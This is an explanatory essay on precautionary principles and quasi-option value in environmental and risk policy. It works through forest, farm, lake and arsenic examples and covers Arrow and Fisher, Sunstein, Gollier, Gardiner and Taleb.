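Whether the council should wait for its survey of the marsh depends on how likely the survey is to change the council's mind and how much a mistake would cost. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) gave economists a way to work this out.

Arrow and Fisher considered a virgin redwood forest that the authorities could either preserve for recreation or open to clear-cut logging, without yet knowing the costs and benefits. Logging would destroy the forest permanently, while preserving it would leave logging possible later. Arrow and Fisher concluded that the authorities should count the loss of that later choice as a cost of logging. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar result by considering whether to run a ring road around Paris through public forests.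 He proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages will make irreversible decisions too often.

Neither result depends on people disliking risk. Even a risk-neutral person, who is indifferent between £5 and a coin toss for £10 or nothing, has a reason to leave the forest standing.

### A forest over two decades

Suppose a government owns a forest. If it develops the land, it earns 6 (in any unit) in each decade from then on, and the forest never comes back. If it preserves the forest, it earns 5 this decade. Next decade the preserved forest will be worth either 10, because biologists have found something valuable in it, or 0, and the two are equally likely. Leaving out discounting, the government has four possible plans:

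| Plan | This decade | Next decade, if the forest is valuable | Next decade, if it is not | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Develop now | 6 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Preserve throughout | 5 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then develop | 5 | 6 | 6 | 11 |
| Wait, learn the forest's value, then decide | 5 | 10 | 6 | 13 |

Developing now comes out ahead of preserving the forest throughout in a conventional cost-benefit analysis, which compares only those two options. Waiting for the biologists' findings is better than either, because the government can then keep the forest if it is valuable and develop it if it isn't.

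If the government waits but learns nothing, it will develop the land next decade anyway, since a certain 6 is better than an average of 5. Learning raises the value of waiting from 11 to 13, so the information is worth 2. But the government should pay at most 1 for the chance to wait, because it could develop today and get 12. The other 1 only offsets the loss from delay, since the forest earns 5 this decade and development would earn 6.

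Economists have used similar names for different measures of the value of keeping a choice open. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, distinguishes the "quasi-option value" of environmental economics from the option value that Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed for business investment. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in an OECD guide to cost-benefit analysis, compares waiting with the better of the two immediate commitments, which gives 1 here. It mentions that some analysts compare waiting with permanent preservation instead, which would give 3. A report that states an option value without saying what waiting was compared with could therefore make a delay look three times as valuable as it is.

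The possibility of waiting changes the government's decision only if development is moderately profitable. If development earned less than 5 a decade, the conventional analysis would already lead the government to keep the forest. If it earned more than about 6.7, the government should develop at once, even though the biologists' findings would still be worth something. Between those figures, the government should wait, although it would develop under the conventional analysis.

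Waiting also does better than a permanent ban, by 13 to 10. The OECD points out that this is true whenever bad news about the forest would make development the better use of the land. Option value is therefore an argument for a moratorium with a review date and against a permanent ban.

### Fisher's three conditions

In a 2001 passage that Sunstein quotes, Fisher gave three conditions for a reversible alternative to gain this extra value. The future costs and benefits must be uncertain, the uncertainty must be likely to shrink or disappear over time, and at least one alternative must be irreversible.

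Removing any one of these from the example makes development the right choice. If everybody knew that the forest would earn 5 next decade, the government would have nothing to find out. If the biologists never reported, waiting would be worth only 11. And if the government could restore the forest at no cost, it should develop now and restore the forest later if the forest turned out to be valuable. That plan earns 6 this decade and an average of 8 in the next, for a total of 14.

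Restoration usually costs something. With the same figures, developing first is still better if restoring the forest would cost less than 2, and waiting is better if it would cost more. This fits the view that irreversibility is a matter of degree. Officials don't have to settle whether a replanted forest is ever the same forest, as long as they are willing to put a price on the difference.

### The irreversible-harm principle

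Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, turned this reasoning into a rule for regulators. When a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or how likely it is, they should buy an "option" to prevent it later. The term comes from finance, where an investor might pay for the right to buy a share at $50 in six months. If the share is then worth only $40, the investor lets the right lapse and loses only what they paid for it. Similarly, a regulator who spends money or imposes restrictions to keep an option open hasn't made a mistake just because the harm turns out to be minor.

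It is worth paying more to keep a choice open when the decision would be harder to reverse. Sunstein gives the example of marriage. Where law or custom makes divorce difficult, people have reason to do far more to keep their options open before they marry. But he gives no formula for the "irreversibility premium" and writes only that its size depends on the details.

This precautionary principle requires little knowledge of how likely a harm is, because not knowing is part of the reason to pay. Keeping the choice open can require inaction, such as leaving the redwoods alone, or action. With climate change, it may mean cutting emissions early, as Judge Posner argued. Sunstein calls this approach "act, then learn", as opposed to "wait and learn".

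The short 2006 statement of the principle omits Fisher's condition about learning. A regulator who followed it literally would pay to keep a choice open even if no better information was ever going to emerge. In his 2008 essay on irreversible harm, Sunstein adds the condition, recommending flexibility if better information will emerge and the flexibility isn't too expensive.

With that condition restored, the principle is hard to object to, but it is also less distinctive than it sounds. Every figure in the forest example is an ordinary average of costs and benefits, and a full calculation would also include the sunk costs of the precautions. The OECD treats option value as a reminder to decide rationally, not as an additional benefit of forests. The principle corrects analyses that assume the government must decide everything today, but it doesn't override cost-benefit analysis itself.

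### Impact statements

The US National Environmental Policy Act has included a procedural form of the same idea. As Sunstein quoted it in 2008, the Act required a federal agency planning, say, a road through a pristine area to publish a statement of the environmental effects that discussed "any irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources" the project would involve.

Such statements can be slow and expensive to produce. Sunstein explains the requirement in terms of option value, since it makes sense to accept the delay and expense of a study before causing an irreversible loss of unknown size. Courts have insisted that agencies prepare the statement before they commit themselves. The government can't use a study of the forest to decide whether to cut it if the trees are already gone. Judge Breyer also thought that omitting this study might do irreparable harm.

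The clause requires officials to look for information but not to prefer the reversible option, and it sets no premium for keeping a choice open. An agency could list a forest among its irretrievable commitments and still log it. The statement also covers only what people can find out before the project begins, whereas the government in the forest example gains from what it learns by waiting a decade.

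### When a delay isn't worth its cost

The premium depends on how accurate the new information will be. Suppose the biologists can offer only an uncertain opinion of the forest's value. If they are right 60 percent of the time or less, the government should develop the land whatever they report, so their opinion is worthless to it. If they are right 75 percent of the time, waiting is worth 11.75, less than the 12 from developing now. Waiting is better only if they are right more than 80 percent of the time.

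The example also assumes that the information arrives by itself. This assumption is common, and *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Epstein, 1980) makes it explicitly. It fits a biological survey better than it fits asbestos. Evidence about mesothelioma came from people who had breathed the dust, so a country that kept asbestos out would have had to learn from countries that didn't. If people can learn about a technology only by using it, as some economic models of AI adoption assume, they may learn very little by waiting.

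The government also needs at least a rough idea of the probabilities. If perfect information is coming, it should wait when the chance of a valuable forest is above one in four. It doesn't need to know that the chance is exactly one half, but it does need some reason to think the chance isn't as low as one in ten. If it has no idea of the chance, waiting could be anywhere from 1 worse than developing now to 3 better.

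The OECD argues that option value remains relevant even when nobody knows the probabilities, because waiting may reveal them. That is true, but the government has to decide whether to pay for the delay before it learns them. Sunstein's essay doesn't help with this decision, because he uses "uncertain" for both known and unknown probabilities. Some people also dislike acting on unknown probabilities, a tendency economists call ambiguity aversion. Gollier and Treich, in *Precautionary principle*, list it as a separate effect that may support precaution. It isn't a form of option value, because it could apply even where nobody expects to learn anything.

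There are few estimates of the premium for real decisions. One study that the OECD describes, of tropical forests in Costa Rica, found that uncertainty about their value justified more conservation, though considerably less than properly valuing the forests' benefits to the rest of the world did. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, the chance to learn more had a much larger effect, but it was a reason to delay the cleanup. People valued being able to wait a year and learn more at over 75 percent of what they would pay for cleaner water.

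### When better science favours less caution now

Epstein compared decision-makers who start with the same beliefs and differ only in how much they expect to learn before a second decision. When the first choice is all-or-nothing and irreversible, expecting to learn more can only favour holding back. Someone who has already committed can't use the new information, so better information raises the value of holding back and leaves the value of committing unchanged. The theory gives less clear answers when regulators must decide how much of something to allow, not just whether to allow it, as they often must.

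For choices of degree, Epstein found a more general condition. Let *x* be the number of acres a planner preserves today, and let *J*(*x*, *π*) be the best result the planner can expect in future, given the beliefs *π* the planner will hold after seeing the new evidence. The future value of preserving one more acre is ∂*J*/∂*x*. If ∂*J*/∂*x* is a convex function of *π*, the prospect of better information favours preserving more today, because better information spreads the planner's possible beliefs further apart, which raises the average of a convex function. If it is concave, the prospect of better information favours preserving less. If it is neither, the answer depends on the particular evidence.

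One of Epstein's examples is a planner who can pave over farmland but can never turn a highway back into a farm. An extra acre of farmland is valuable if the planner later wants more farmland. If the planner later wants to pave more land, the extra acre neither adds to nor reduces the value of that choice. Good news about farming therefore raises the value of the acre by more than bad news can lower it, and a planner who expects to learn more should pave less.

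Saving money is different, because the prospect of learning more can either increase or reduce it. Suppose someone must decide how much to spend this year, and will learn next year how well investments are going to pay. Spending is irreversible, which is a reason to save more now and keep the money available for a good investment. But the information will also make the person better off in future, which is a reason to spend more now. In Epstein's model, the net effect depends on relative risk aversion, a number that measures how quickly extra money loses its value as a person gets richer. The prospect of learning increases saving if this number is below 1, has no effect if it is exactly 1, and reduces saving if it is above 1.

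Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, applied this approach to the Rio wording, which they interpreted as a claim that future scientific progress does not justify delaying prevention. In their model, a society consumes an amount *c*₁ of some product now and *c*₂ later, and the product may turn out to be toxic. The later damage is *x*(*δc*₁ + *c*₂), where *x* is the unknown severity and *δ* is the share of the earlier consumption that is still harmful. The society chooses its consumption to maximise

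*u*(*c*₁) + E[*v*(*c*₂ − *x*(*δc*₁ + *c*₂))],

where *u* and *v* are the utility of consumption now and later, and E is the average over what the society may learn and how severe the damage may be. Gollier and colleagues then compared two such societies that face the same risk, one of which expects better research.

Gollier and colleagues found that a society expecting better research should consume less today only if its "prudence", which measures how strongly people save to protect themselves against future risks, is more than twice its risk aversion, or −*v*‴/*v*″ > 2(−*v*″/*v*′). Under the common assumption that *v*′(*c*) = *c*^(−*γ*), where *γ* is relative risk aversion, prudence is (*γ* + 1)/*c* and risk aversion is *γ*/*c*, so the condition holds only if *γ* is below 1. Estimates of *γ* range from 0.1 to 100, according to Gollier and colleagues, and it would have to be about 30 to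 explain why shares have earned so much more than safe investments. Even when prudence is more than twice risk aversion, the result is guaranteed only under further restrictions, such as a particular family of utility functions or a risk with just two possible outcomes.

The forest example avoids this problem because developing or preserving the forest today affects next decade only by changing what the government can do then. In the toxic product model, today's consumption also harms people later, whatever they decide. Better research will help those people limit the damage, so a society can worry less about them and consume more now. But their choices will also depend on what the research finds, which could be very good or very bad news, and a prudent society prepares for that by consuming less.

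Gollier and colleagues also added irreversibility, in the sense that nobody can remove the toxic product faster than it decays. They calculated today's best level of consumption for three values of *γ*, using a numerical example in which the quality of the expected research could vary:

| *γ* | Effect of better research without irreversibility | Effect of better research with irreversibility |
|---|---|---|
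| 0.5 | Consumption falls from 10 to 4 | Consumption falls from 10 to below 2 |
| 1 | None | Consumption falls once the research is good enough |
| 2 | Consumption rises | Consumption falls over one range and rises over another |

Irreversibility thus favours caution, as Arrow and Fisher's work would suggest, but not always strongly enough to decide the matter. Gollier and colleagues note that many climate models of the 1990s used a *γ* of 1. They suggest that this and the lack of an irreversibility constraint may explain why learning hardly mattered in those models. Other writers had used the findings to argue for modest cuts in emissions.

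Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) defended the original result in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*. They argued that learning favours flexibility more widely than the later papers imply, and that the condition of Gollier and colleagues is sufficient but not necessary. The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because the condition on prudence helps to guarantee that any improvement in research will favour caution. Without it, a particular improvement may still do so, as happens over part of the range when *γ* is 2 and the damage is irreversible.

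Narain and colleagues also reconsidered a firm that must order machines before it knows the price of its product. Epstein had found that the prospect of learning could either raise or lower the order. They replied that the flexible choice isn't always the smaller order. If workers can easily do the machines' job, a firm can adjust its output over a wider range when it has few machines. If they can't, it has a wider range with many machines. In both cases, learning moves the firm towards the more flexible choice. Under a related test in *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, the effect holds if information becomes more valuable as flexibility increases.

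They accepted that the savings example is a real exception. In their simulations, learning reduced saving only when people were unwilling to move consumption from one period to another, regardless of how much they disliked risk. They considered this a special case because analysts normally add up the discounted benefits from each period. Adding them up seems reasonable for a forest or a marsh, which makes little difference to how rich a whole society is. It seems less reasonable for a harm large enough to leave a later generation much poorer, because an extra loss would hurt that generation far more than it would hurt people today.

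## What do versions limited to catastrophe require?

Some authors reserve precaution for catastrophic losses. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) argued that when a catastrophe is possible, it makes sense to take precautions against the worst case. His main example was climate change, but he also applied the principle to avian flu, genetically modified food, endangered species and terrorism. Sunstein was by then a prominent critic of broader precautionary principles, and limiting the principle to catastrophes avoids part of his own criticism, because few activities could cause one.

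### Sunstein's three grounds

People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of a truly catastrophic loss, which is its size multiplied by its probability. Suppose a laboratory has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of releasing a virus that would kill 10 million people. That is an average of 1,000 deaths a year, but officials may well treat 1 in 10,000 as zero. Sunstein gives this mistake as one reason for the principle. But Farber (2012), in *Uncertainty*, cites Sunstein's argument that precautionary principles often seem helpful only because of "probability neglect", in which people dwell on how bad an outcome would be and forget how unlikely it is. People could easily make these nearly opposite mistakes at different times, and multiplying size by probability would correct either.

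Sunstein next argues that politicians may delay precautions because they cost money immediately, while the benefits may not arrive until long after the politicians who paid for them have left office. Steel explained late regulation in much the same way. This is a reason to limit politicians' discretion, but it doesn't show how much they should spend.

The remaining justification is the difference between risk and uncertainty. Calculating an expected value requires a probability, and for extreme events there is often no good estimate. Farber explains why with the idea of a "fat tail". If outcomes follow a bell curve, as people's heights roughly do, extreme ones quickly become so rare that planners can ignore them. Extreme outcomes stay much more likely in a fat-tailed distribution, often because of feedback. For example, when a microphone is picking up its own loudspeaker, turning the volume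 down slightly helps a little, but turning it up slightly can produce a shriek.

Extreme events are rare even when the tail is fat, so past records contain few of them and don't show how fat the tail is. Farber also describes the economist Martin Weitzman's result that people who are unsure of a distribution's exact shape may have to act as if its tail were fat, even if the true tail is thin.

Officials who knew the probabilities would not need Sunstein's principle if they correctly multiplied the size of each harm by its probability and cared about the distant future. When officials don't know the probabilities, they need some other way to choose.

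### When the worst case decides

Maximin, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad, requires no probabilities. Suppose a farmer must choose between two crops without knowing whether the year will be wet or dry. The harvests, in tonnes, are:

| | Wet year | Dry year |
|---|---|---|
| Millet | 7 | 6 |
| Maize | 15 | 5 |

A farmer who follows maximin compares the worst yields, 6 tonnes of millet and 5 of maize, and plants millet. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the same figures, without the crops, to show that this can be excessively cautious. If only one year in a hundred is dry, maize yields 14.9 tonnes on average and millet 6.99. Millet has the higher average only if more than eight years in nine are dry. Maximin favours millet however rare dry years are, so the farmer may give up a large and very likely gain to avoid losing one tonne.

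Planting millet looks more sensible if the farmer's family needs 6 tonnes to get through the winter. A harvest of 5 would then leave them hungry, while most of a harvest of 15 would be surplus.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner used this kind of difference to limit maximin. In 2006 he proposed four conditions for using it, drawing on the political philosopher John Rawls:

- Nobody has reliable knowledge of how likely the outcomes are.
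- The people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes are realistic, so only credible threats count.

The guaranteed minimum must also be acceptable. A farmer with a century of rainfall records would not meet the first condition, and a farmer who hoped to pay for a child's education by selling surplus maize would probably not meet the second.

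Gardiner relies on the second condition to avoid throwing away likely gains, but it also makes the principle much narrower. Most technologies that might cause a catastrophe attract interest because people care a great deal about the possible gains. The economist Jonathan Aldred keeps the principle in such cases by reading the condition to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could outweigh them. On this reading, people can value the gains and still refuse the risk.

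Catriona McKinnon makes a moral argument for taking precautions against catastrophic climate change. She compares "Unnecessary Expenditure", in which people pay for precautions that turn out to be needless, with "Methane Nightmare", in which they take none and survival on Earth becomes very difficult or impossible. She thinks justice requires making the worst-off group as well off as possible, including groups not yet born, and the nightmare would be far worse for them than wasted money would be for anyone today. She also argues that people shouldn't impose conditions on later generations that they couldn't accept themselves. Her comparison is persuasive when wasted money is the worst that precaution can do, but less so if the expense would keep poor countries poor.

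Gardiner thinks his principle matches ordinary judgments, and gives buying insurance as an everyday example. But insurance doesn't fit his first condition well, because insurers have good statistics on house fires and car accidents. Homeowners who know that a fire is very unlikely still insure against it. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) handles such cases better. It distinguishes dislike of unknown probabilities from risk-avoidance, which means giving extra attention to worse outcomes even when the probabilities are known, and argues that risk-avoidance is the better foundation for precaution. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) denies that Gardiner's principle matches our judgments about the central cases, and finds a better match in a handful of practices that navigators use.

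Farber would keep some of the likely gains by scoring each option on its best case as well as its worst. The score is

*α* × (worst case) + (1 − *α*) × (best case),

where *α* is a number between 0 and 1 that measures pessimism. When *α* is 1, the rule is the same as maximin. The farmer's scores are 7 − *α* for millet and 15 − 10*α* for maize, so only a farmer with an *α* above 8/9 would plant millet.

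Regulators can use the same rule when experts disagree about which model to trust. In one of Farber's examples, one model predicts an average harm of $1 billion and another $10 billion, and nobody knows how likely either is to be right. With an *α* of 0.7 and no further adjustment for risk aversion, an official would treat the harm as $7.3 billion. Farber concludes that the rule supports strong precautions on climate change but weaker ones on nanotechnology. There is no correct value of *α*, and Farber thinks choosing one is a value judgment that politicians should make openly, not one that should be hidden in experts' calculations.

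### The lake again

Hansson (1997), in *The Limits of Precaution*, considered maximin as a formal version of the precautionary principle. His figures for the dying lake are below, together with each result's regret, or shortfall from the best available:

| | Iron acetate saves the lake | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway | Worst figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result of adding iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 | −17 |
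| Result of doing nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 | −12 |
| Regret from adding iron acetate | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Regret from doing nothing | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

(The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy prints the first result as 5, but its regret of 7 for doing nothing is correct only if the result is −5.)

Maximin favours doing nothing, but minimax regret favours using the chemical, because missing a chance to save the lake would be a larger mistake than treating it needlessly.

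The economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to forgone benefits. It can also support a precaution that might not work, if the damage from omitting it would be large enough. Hansson prefers maximin because he thinks taking precautions means avoiding the worst outcome, and adding iron acetate could lead to poisoned animals as well as a dead lake. Maximin also needs only a ranking of the outcomes, whereas minimax regret needs numerical values for them. Farber's rule gives the same result as maximin here for any value of *α*, because doing nothing has both the better worst case and the better best case.

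Maximin's advice about the lake depends entirely on taking seriously the experts who think it will die anyway. If officials dismissed that opinion as far-fetched, the worst result of adding the chemical would be −5, and maximin would favour adding it. Hansson accepts that anyone using the rule has to exclude far-fetched scenarios, and that a principled line is hard to draw.

He also warns that caution in each decision can increase the overall risk. For example, a doctor who prescribes antibiotics whenever an infection might be bacterial avoids the worst case for each patient, but if doctors across a country do this, bacteria will become resistant.

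### Hartzell-Nichols's principle

After criticizing precautionary principles for leaving terms undefined, Lauren Hartzell (later Hartzell-Nichols) proposed one that defines its terms but covers only catastrophes. She thinks people should write separate principles for narrow ranges of threats instead of looking for a single precautionary principle. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, her version has eight conditions, which specify what counts as a catastrophe, how much people must know about the threat, and which precautions are appropriate. When the conditions hold, the principle requires precautions rather than merely permitting them.

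The principle comes with a decision procedure. Decision-makers draw on every available source of information and estimate how likely the harm is under different scenarios. They then list the possible precautions, assess how well each would work, and name the people or institutions responsible for carrying them out. Naming someone matters for a threat like climate change, where every government can agree that precautions are necessary but wait for another to take them.

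Hartzell-Nichols's principle uses much more information than maximin does. A committee that followed it at the lake would ask how plausible each opinion was and whether a smaller dose of iron acetate might work, instead of choosing only by the worst entry in each row. This makes her principle more sensible but less mechanical, so two careful committees could reach different conclusions about the same threat.

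### Why ruin might be different

*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) limits the principle to an even smaller class of harms, which it calls "ruin". Ruin is a loss from which a whole system can never recover, such as the extinction of humanity. The paper compares it to a gambler losing everything and being unable to return to the table. It accepts ordinary cost-benefit analysis for harms that stay local.

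Their first argument is that small risks of ruin accumulate. A small chance of ruin may look acceptable once, but then it looks acceptable the next time too. If each exposure carries a probability *p* of ruin, the chance of surviving *n* exposures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Taleb and colleagues use the example of a 1 in 10,000 chance, which leaves a 99 percent chance of surviving 100 exposures but only about a 37 percent chance of surviving 10,000. If the exposures continue without end, ruin is practically certain. They conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if the ruin were inevitable.

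This calculation assumes that people keep taking the risk, that it stays the same size, and that each exposure is independent of the others. The last assumption often fails for a new technology. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a technology will destroy everything on its first use, and that otherwise it is completely safe. Surviving the first use then shows that it is safe, and the chance of surviving 100 uses is 99 percent. If each use instead carries an independent risk that starts at 1 percent and halves each time, the chance of surviving forever is about 98 percent. For independent exposures that each leave some chance of survival, eventual ruin is certain only if the probabilities of ruin add up to infinity.

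Repetition is therefore a good reason to count risks of ruin together instead of approving each one separately, but it doesn't require banning them all. A government could set a limit on the total risk it would accept over a century and refuse any project that would push the total over the limit, although it would need to know the probabilities.

Taleb and colleagues also argue that the harm is infinite because ruin lasts forever. Any probability above zero, multiplied by an infinite harm, is infinite, so no finite benefit can outweigh it. But this makes a one-in-a-billion chance of ruin as bad as a one-in-two chance, and an official choosing between them would have no reason to prefer the smaller one. Yet Taleb and colleagues write that a rise in the probability of ruin from 10⁻⁴⁰ to 10⁻³⁰ is "not quite worrisome", which is sensible but inconsistent with treating the harm as infinite. Humanity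 presumably won't last forever anyway, so extinction may be an enormous but finite loss, in which case its probability matters. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (Stefánsson 2018) proves a related difficulty, that two plausible versions of the principle are hard to reconcile with accepting any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods.

Taleb and colleagues' knowledge condition is more useful than the infinite cost. They ask whether a harm could spread through the whole system if it occurred. They don't require evidence that an activity does harm, because evidence of ruin would come too late. Someone who steps in front of a car, for example, doesn't cause other people to do the same. A nuclear accident can be terrible but stays fairly local, so they would leave small amounts of nuclear power to cost-benefit analysis. They also exclude vaccination from the principle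 because they see no systemic risk in it. Genetically modified crops can crossbreed with wild plants and spread out of control, so they would severely restrict these crops unless proponents showed with near-certainty that they were safe.

A gene could, however, spread to every field in the world and do no harm. Taleb and colleagues argue that generations of local trial and error weeded out dangerous varieties of traditional crops, while engineered crops skip this process and then cover huge areas. That is a reason to think a mistake would spread widely and be hard to correct. They say much less about how such a mistake could destroy the food supply or end human life, which is the kind of harm their principle requires.

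They also prefer to remove the source of a threat, or build barriers that keep failures local, rather than do everything possible, because new interventions can create new systemic risks. On this view, reducing emissions would be a better response to climate change than spraying particles into the atmosphere to cool the planet.

### Far-fetched catastrophes

If the mere possibility of catastrophe were enough to justify precautions, faint possibilities would dominate every decision. Martin Peterson formulated a rule that excludes an option if it has any chance, however small, of an outcome worse than some fixed level. Few options could pass, since people can imagine some way for almost anything to lead to the end of the world. Neil Manson has pointed out that even the precautions might lead to catastrophe.

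One solution is to require the threat to be plausible, as Gardiner's fourth condition does. The philosopher David Resnik would judge plausibility by whether there are scientific arguments for the threat, for example that it fits with what scientists already know, explains the evidence, or resembles something that has happened before.

In *How to think responsibly about the climate crisis, via precautionary reasoning*, Read similarly distinguishes real possibilities from merely logical ones. He relies on Ludwig Wittgenstein's observation that every inquiry takes some things for granted, such as that the Earth has existed for more than fifty years. A threat that could arise only if such things were false doesn't call for precautions. This rules out the wildest scenarios but not disputed scientific claims, such as the opinion that the lake will die whatever anyone does.

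Taleb and colleagues, who include Read, answer two of their critics' objections based on far-fetched scenarios. The first is that a precautionary person would have to act as if the Loch Ness monster existed. They reply that the monster could do no harm outside Loch Ness, so it wouldn't threaten ruin even if it were real. The second is that scratching your nose might end life on Earth, as in the popular idea that a butterfly can cause a hurricane. They reply that nature has survived trillions of small variations. That record is weaker evidence than its length suggests, because people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. The stronger reason to dismiss the scenario is that nobody has described how scratching your nose could do this.

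A plausible threat can still be very improbable. An asteroid strike would pass any test of plausibility, since one probably killed the dinosaurs, but the chance of another that size this year is tiny. Some philosophers argue that once a huge harm is scientifically plausible, its probability hardly matters. That seems wrong, because a government would then have to spend as much on asteroids as on a pandemic that had already begun in another country. Resnik avoids this by requiring only "reasonable" measures, which must be effective and in proportion to the threat, so a few telescopes to look for asteroids would qualify.

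Another solution is a probability cut-off, below which officials ignore a threat. Some regulators, for example, ignore ordinary hazards that give no individual more than a one-in-a-million chance of dying. But a cut-off for individual risk can't distinguish a catastrophe from scattered accidents. If eight billion people each have a separate one-in-a-million chance of dying, about 8,000 will die. Each person's risk is the same if a single event has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody, but that event would end humanity.

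A probability cut-off for the catastrophe itself would fix this, but not the problem of repetition. If officials ignored every chance of ruin below 1 percent and approved 100 independent projects at 0.9 percent each, the chance of surviving all of them would be about 40 percent, so the cut-off would have to apply to the combined risk. It would also require probabilities, which are often missing in the cases maximin was supposed to handle. A plausibility test needs less information, so it is probably the better way to decide which threats deserve attention, but it can't determine how much to spend on them.

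### Is a special principle needed?

When nobody knows how likely the outcomes are, Greg Bognar would treat them as equally likely and choose the option with the highest average value. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he concludes that this method leads to the same choice as Gardiner's principle wherever Gardiner's conditions hold, and also works where they don't, which would make the principle redundant.

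Suppose a project will either bring a gain of 5 or cause a catastrophe worth −1,000, and cancelling it is worth 0. Under maximin, the government cancels it. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the project is worth −497.5 on average, so Bognar would cancel it too. In the lake example, his method gives −9 for adding the chemical and −8 for doing nothing, so it again gives the same result as maximin, but by a margin of only 1.

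The agreement depends on how people count the outcomes. If analysts distinguish 300 equally likely outcomes of the project and only one is the catastrophe, the average outcome becomes a gain of 1.65. Bognar's method would then approve the project, while maximin would still reject it. Bognar could reply that people who care little about the gain, as Gardiner requires, should give it a value much lower than 5. At 0.1, the two methods would agree unless there were more than 10,000 harmless outcomes for every catastrophe. So Bognar is right about many of the cases Gardiner has in mind, but not all. Hansson's objection to invented probabilities would still apply.

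Some arguments for special caution rely only on averaging the damage across possible outcomes. Taleb and colleagues point out that a fall from ten metres injures a person more than ten times as badly as a fall from one metre, and they argue that doubts about climate models are therefore a reason for more precaution. Suppose the damage from warming is the square of the temperature rise. If the rise will certainly be 3 degrees, the damage is 9. If it is equally likely to be 1 degree or 5, the average rise is still 3, but the average damage is 13. A competent cost-benefit analysis would include this increase without any precautionary principle.

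Bognar (2011), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Climate Change Policy?*, suggests that a principle from prioritarianism can capture the precautionary approach. Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off the person who receives it. A climate catastrophe would leave many people very badly off, so prioritarians would give preventing it more weight than its average monetary cost alone would justify. Risk aversion would also give extra weight to bad outcomes, whoever suffers them, and neither view requires considering only the worst case, as maximin does.

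A precautionary principle might change what governments do even where it gives the same advice as ordinary risk management. The usual reply to Bognar is that ordinary risk management permits precaution but doesn't require it, and in practice tends to give it too little weight. This is close to Sunstein's point about delay. An analyst may show that a flood barrier is worth building, and ministers may agree but still postpone it every year until after the next election. A law requiring them to build it would then be useful, even if it only repeated the analyst's recommendation.

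## If inaction also does lasting harm, does the principle forbid everything?

A law requiring ministers to protect a town with a flood barrier could also do harm, because the barrier might destroy a salt marsh and use money that ministers could have spent on hospitals. A principle that covers every threat of harm applies to these harms as well as to the flood, so it seems to forbid both building the barrier and leaving the town without one. This is the paralysis objection, and Sunstein gave the best-known version of it in 2002.

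He criticized a strong principle under which governments must regulate any possible danger to the environment or to people's health and safety, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. As he defined it, the principle doesn't cover threats with no scientific plausibility. He objected that it gives no guidance, not that it is too cautious. Regulation creates risks too, so the principle "condemns the very steps that it requires", as he wrote in *Precautions & nature*.

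### Arsenic in drinking water

In the early 2000s the US government was deciding whether to lower the legal limit for arsenic in drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10. In the worst case that Sunstein describes, the old limit was causing more than 100 deaths a year. Lowering it would cost over $200 million a year and might save as few as six lives.

The strong principle seems to favour the lower limit, since the threat to life is plausible and the expense is no excuse. But the Environmental Protection Agency worried that higher costs would lead people to switch from the public supply to private wells, which were highly contaminated. The expense might also kill people indirectly, because richer people tend to be healthier. Researchers' estimates include one death for every $7 million, $15 million or $50 million that regulation costs. At $200 million a year, that is about 29, 13 or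 4 deaths a year.

On these figures, the lower limit could prevent more than 90 deaths a year on balance or cause more than 20, even before counting anyone who switches to a well. Since either choice might kill people, the strong principle forbids both. Sunstein doesn't endorse any of the estimates, and he acknowledges that experts dispute the link between spending and deaths. His argument doesn't depend on settling that dispute, because the principle he is criticising applies even when the evidence is speculative.

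Regulation can also do harm by delaying something useful. Long trials protect patients from dangerous drugs, but some patients die waiting for drugs that would have saved them. In other cases, people replace what the government bans with something that is also dangerous. Substitutes for asbestos carry risks of their own, and a country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal.

Sunstein thinks many people find the principle helpful, even if it forbids everything, because they notice some risks and overlook others. People mind losing what they have more than missing a gain, they tend to assume that nature is benign, and they worry most about dangers that come easily to mind. During the sniper shootings around Washington in October 2002, some residents took precautions that involved extra driving, which probably put them in more danger. If he is right, people can get advice from the principle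 only after picking one risk to worry about, and their choice of risk determines the advice.

### When a precaution can't be undone

Limiting the principle to irreversible harm doesn't avoid the problem. In 2008 Sunstein raised the same objection to the irreversible-harm principle he had proposed. Cutting emissions to prevent lasting damage to the climate may lead countries to build more nuclear power stations, which could also do lasting damage. The principle might then both require and prohibit the same measure on grounds of safety.

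Countries can sometimes avoid this conflict by choosing a third option, such as solar power. Sunstein replied that the alternatives raised problems of feasibility and expense. Solar power has become much cheaper since he wrote, which weakens his example, but his argument still applies where there is no good third option.

Almost every precaution uses up labour and materials that nobody can get back. If these sunk costs count as irreversible harms, the principle applies to nearly every precaution.

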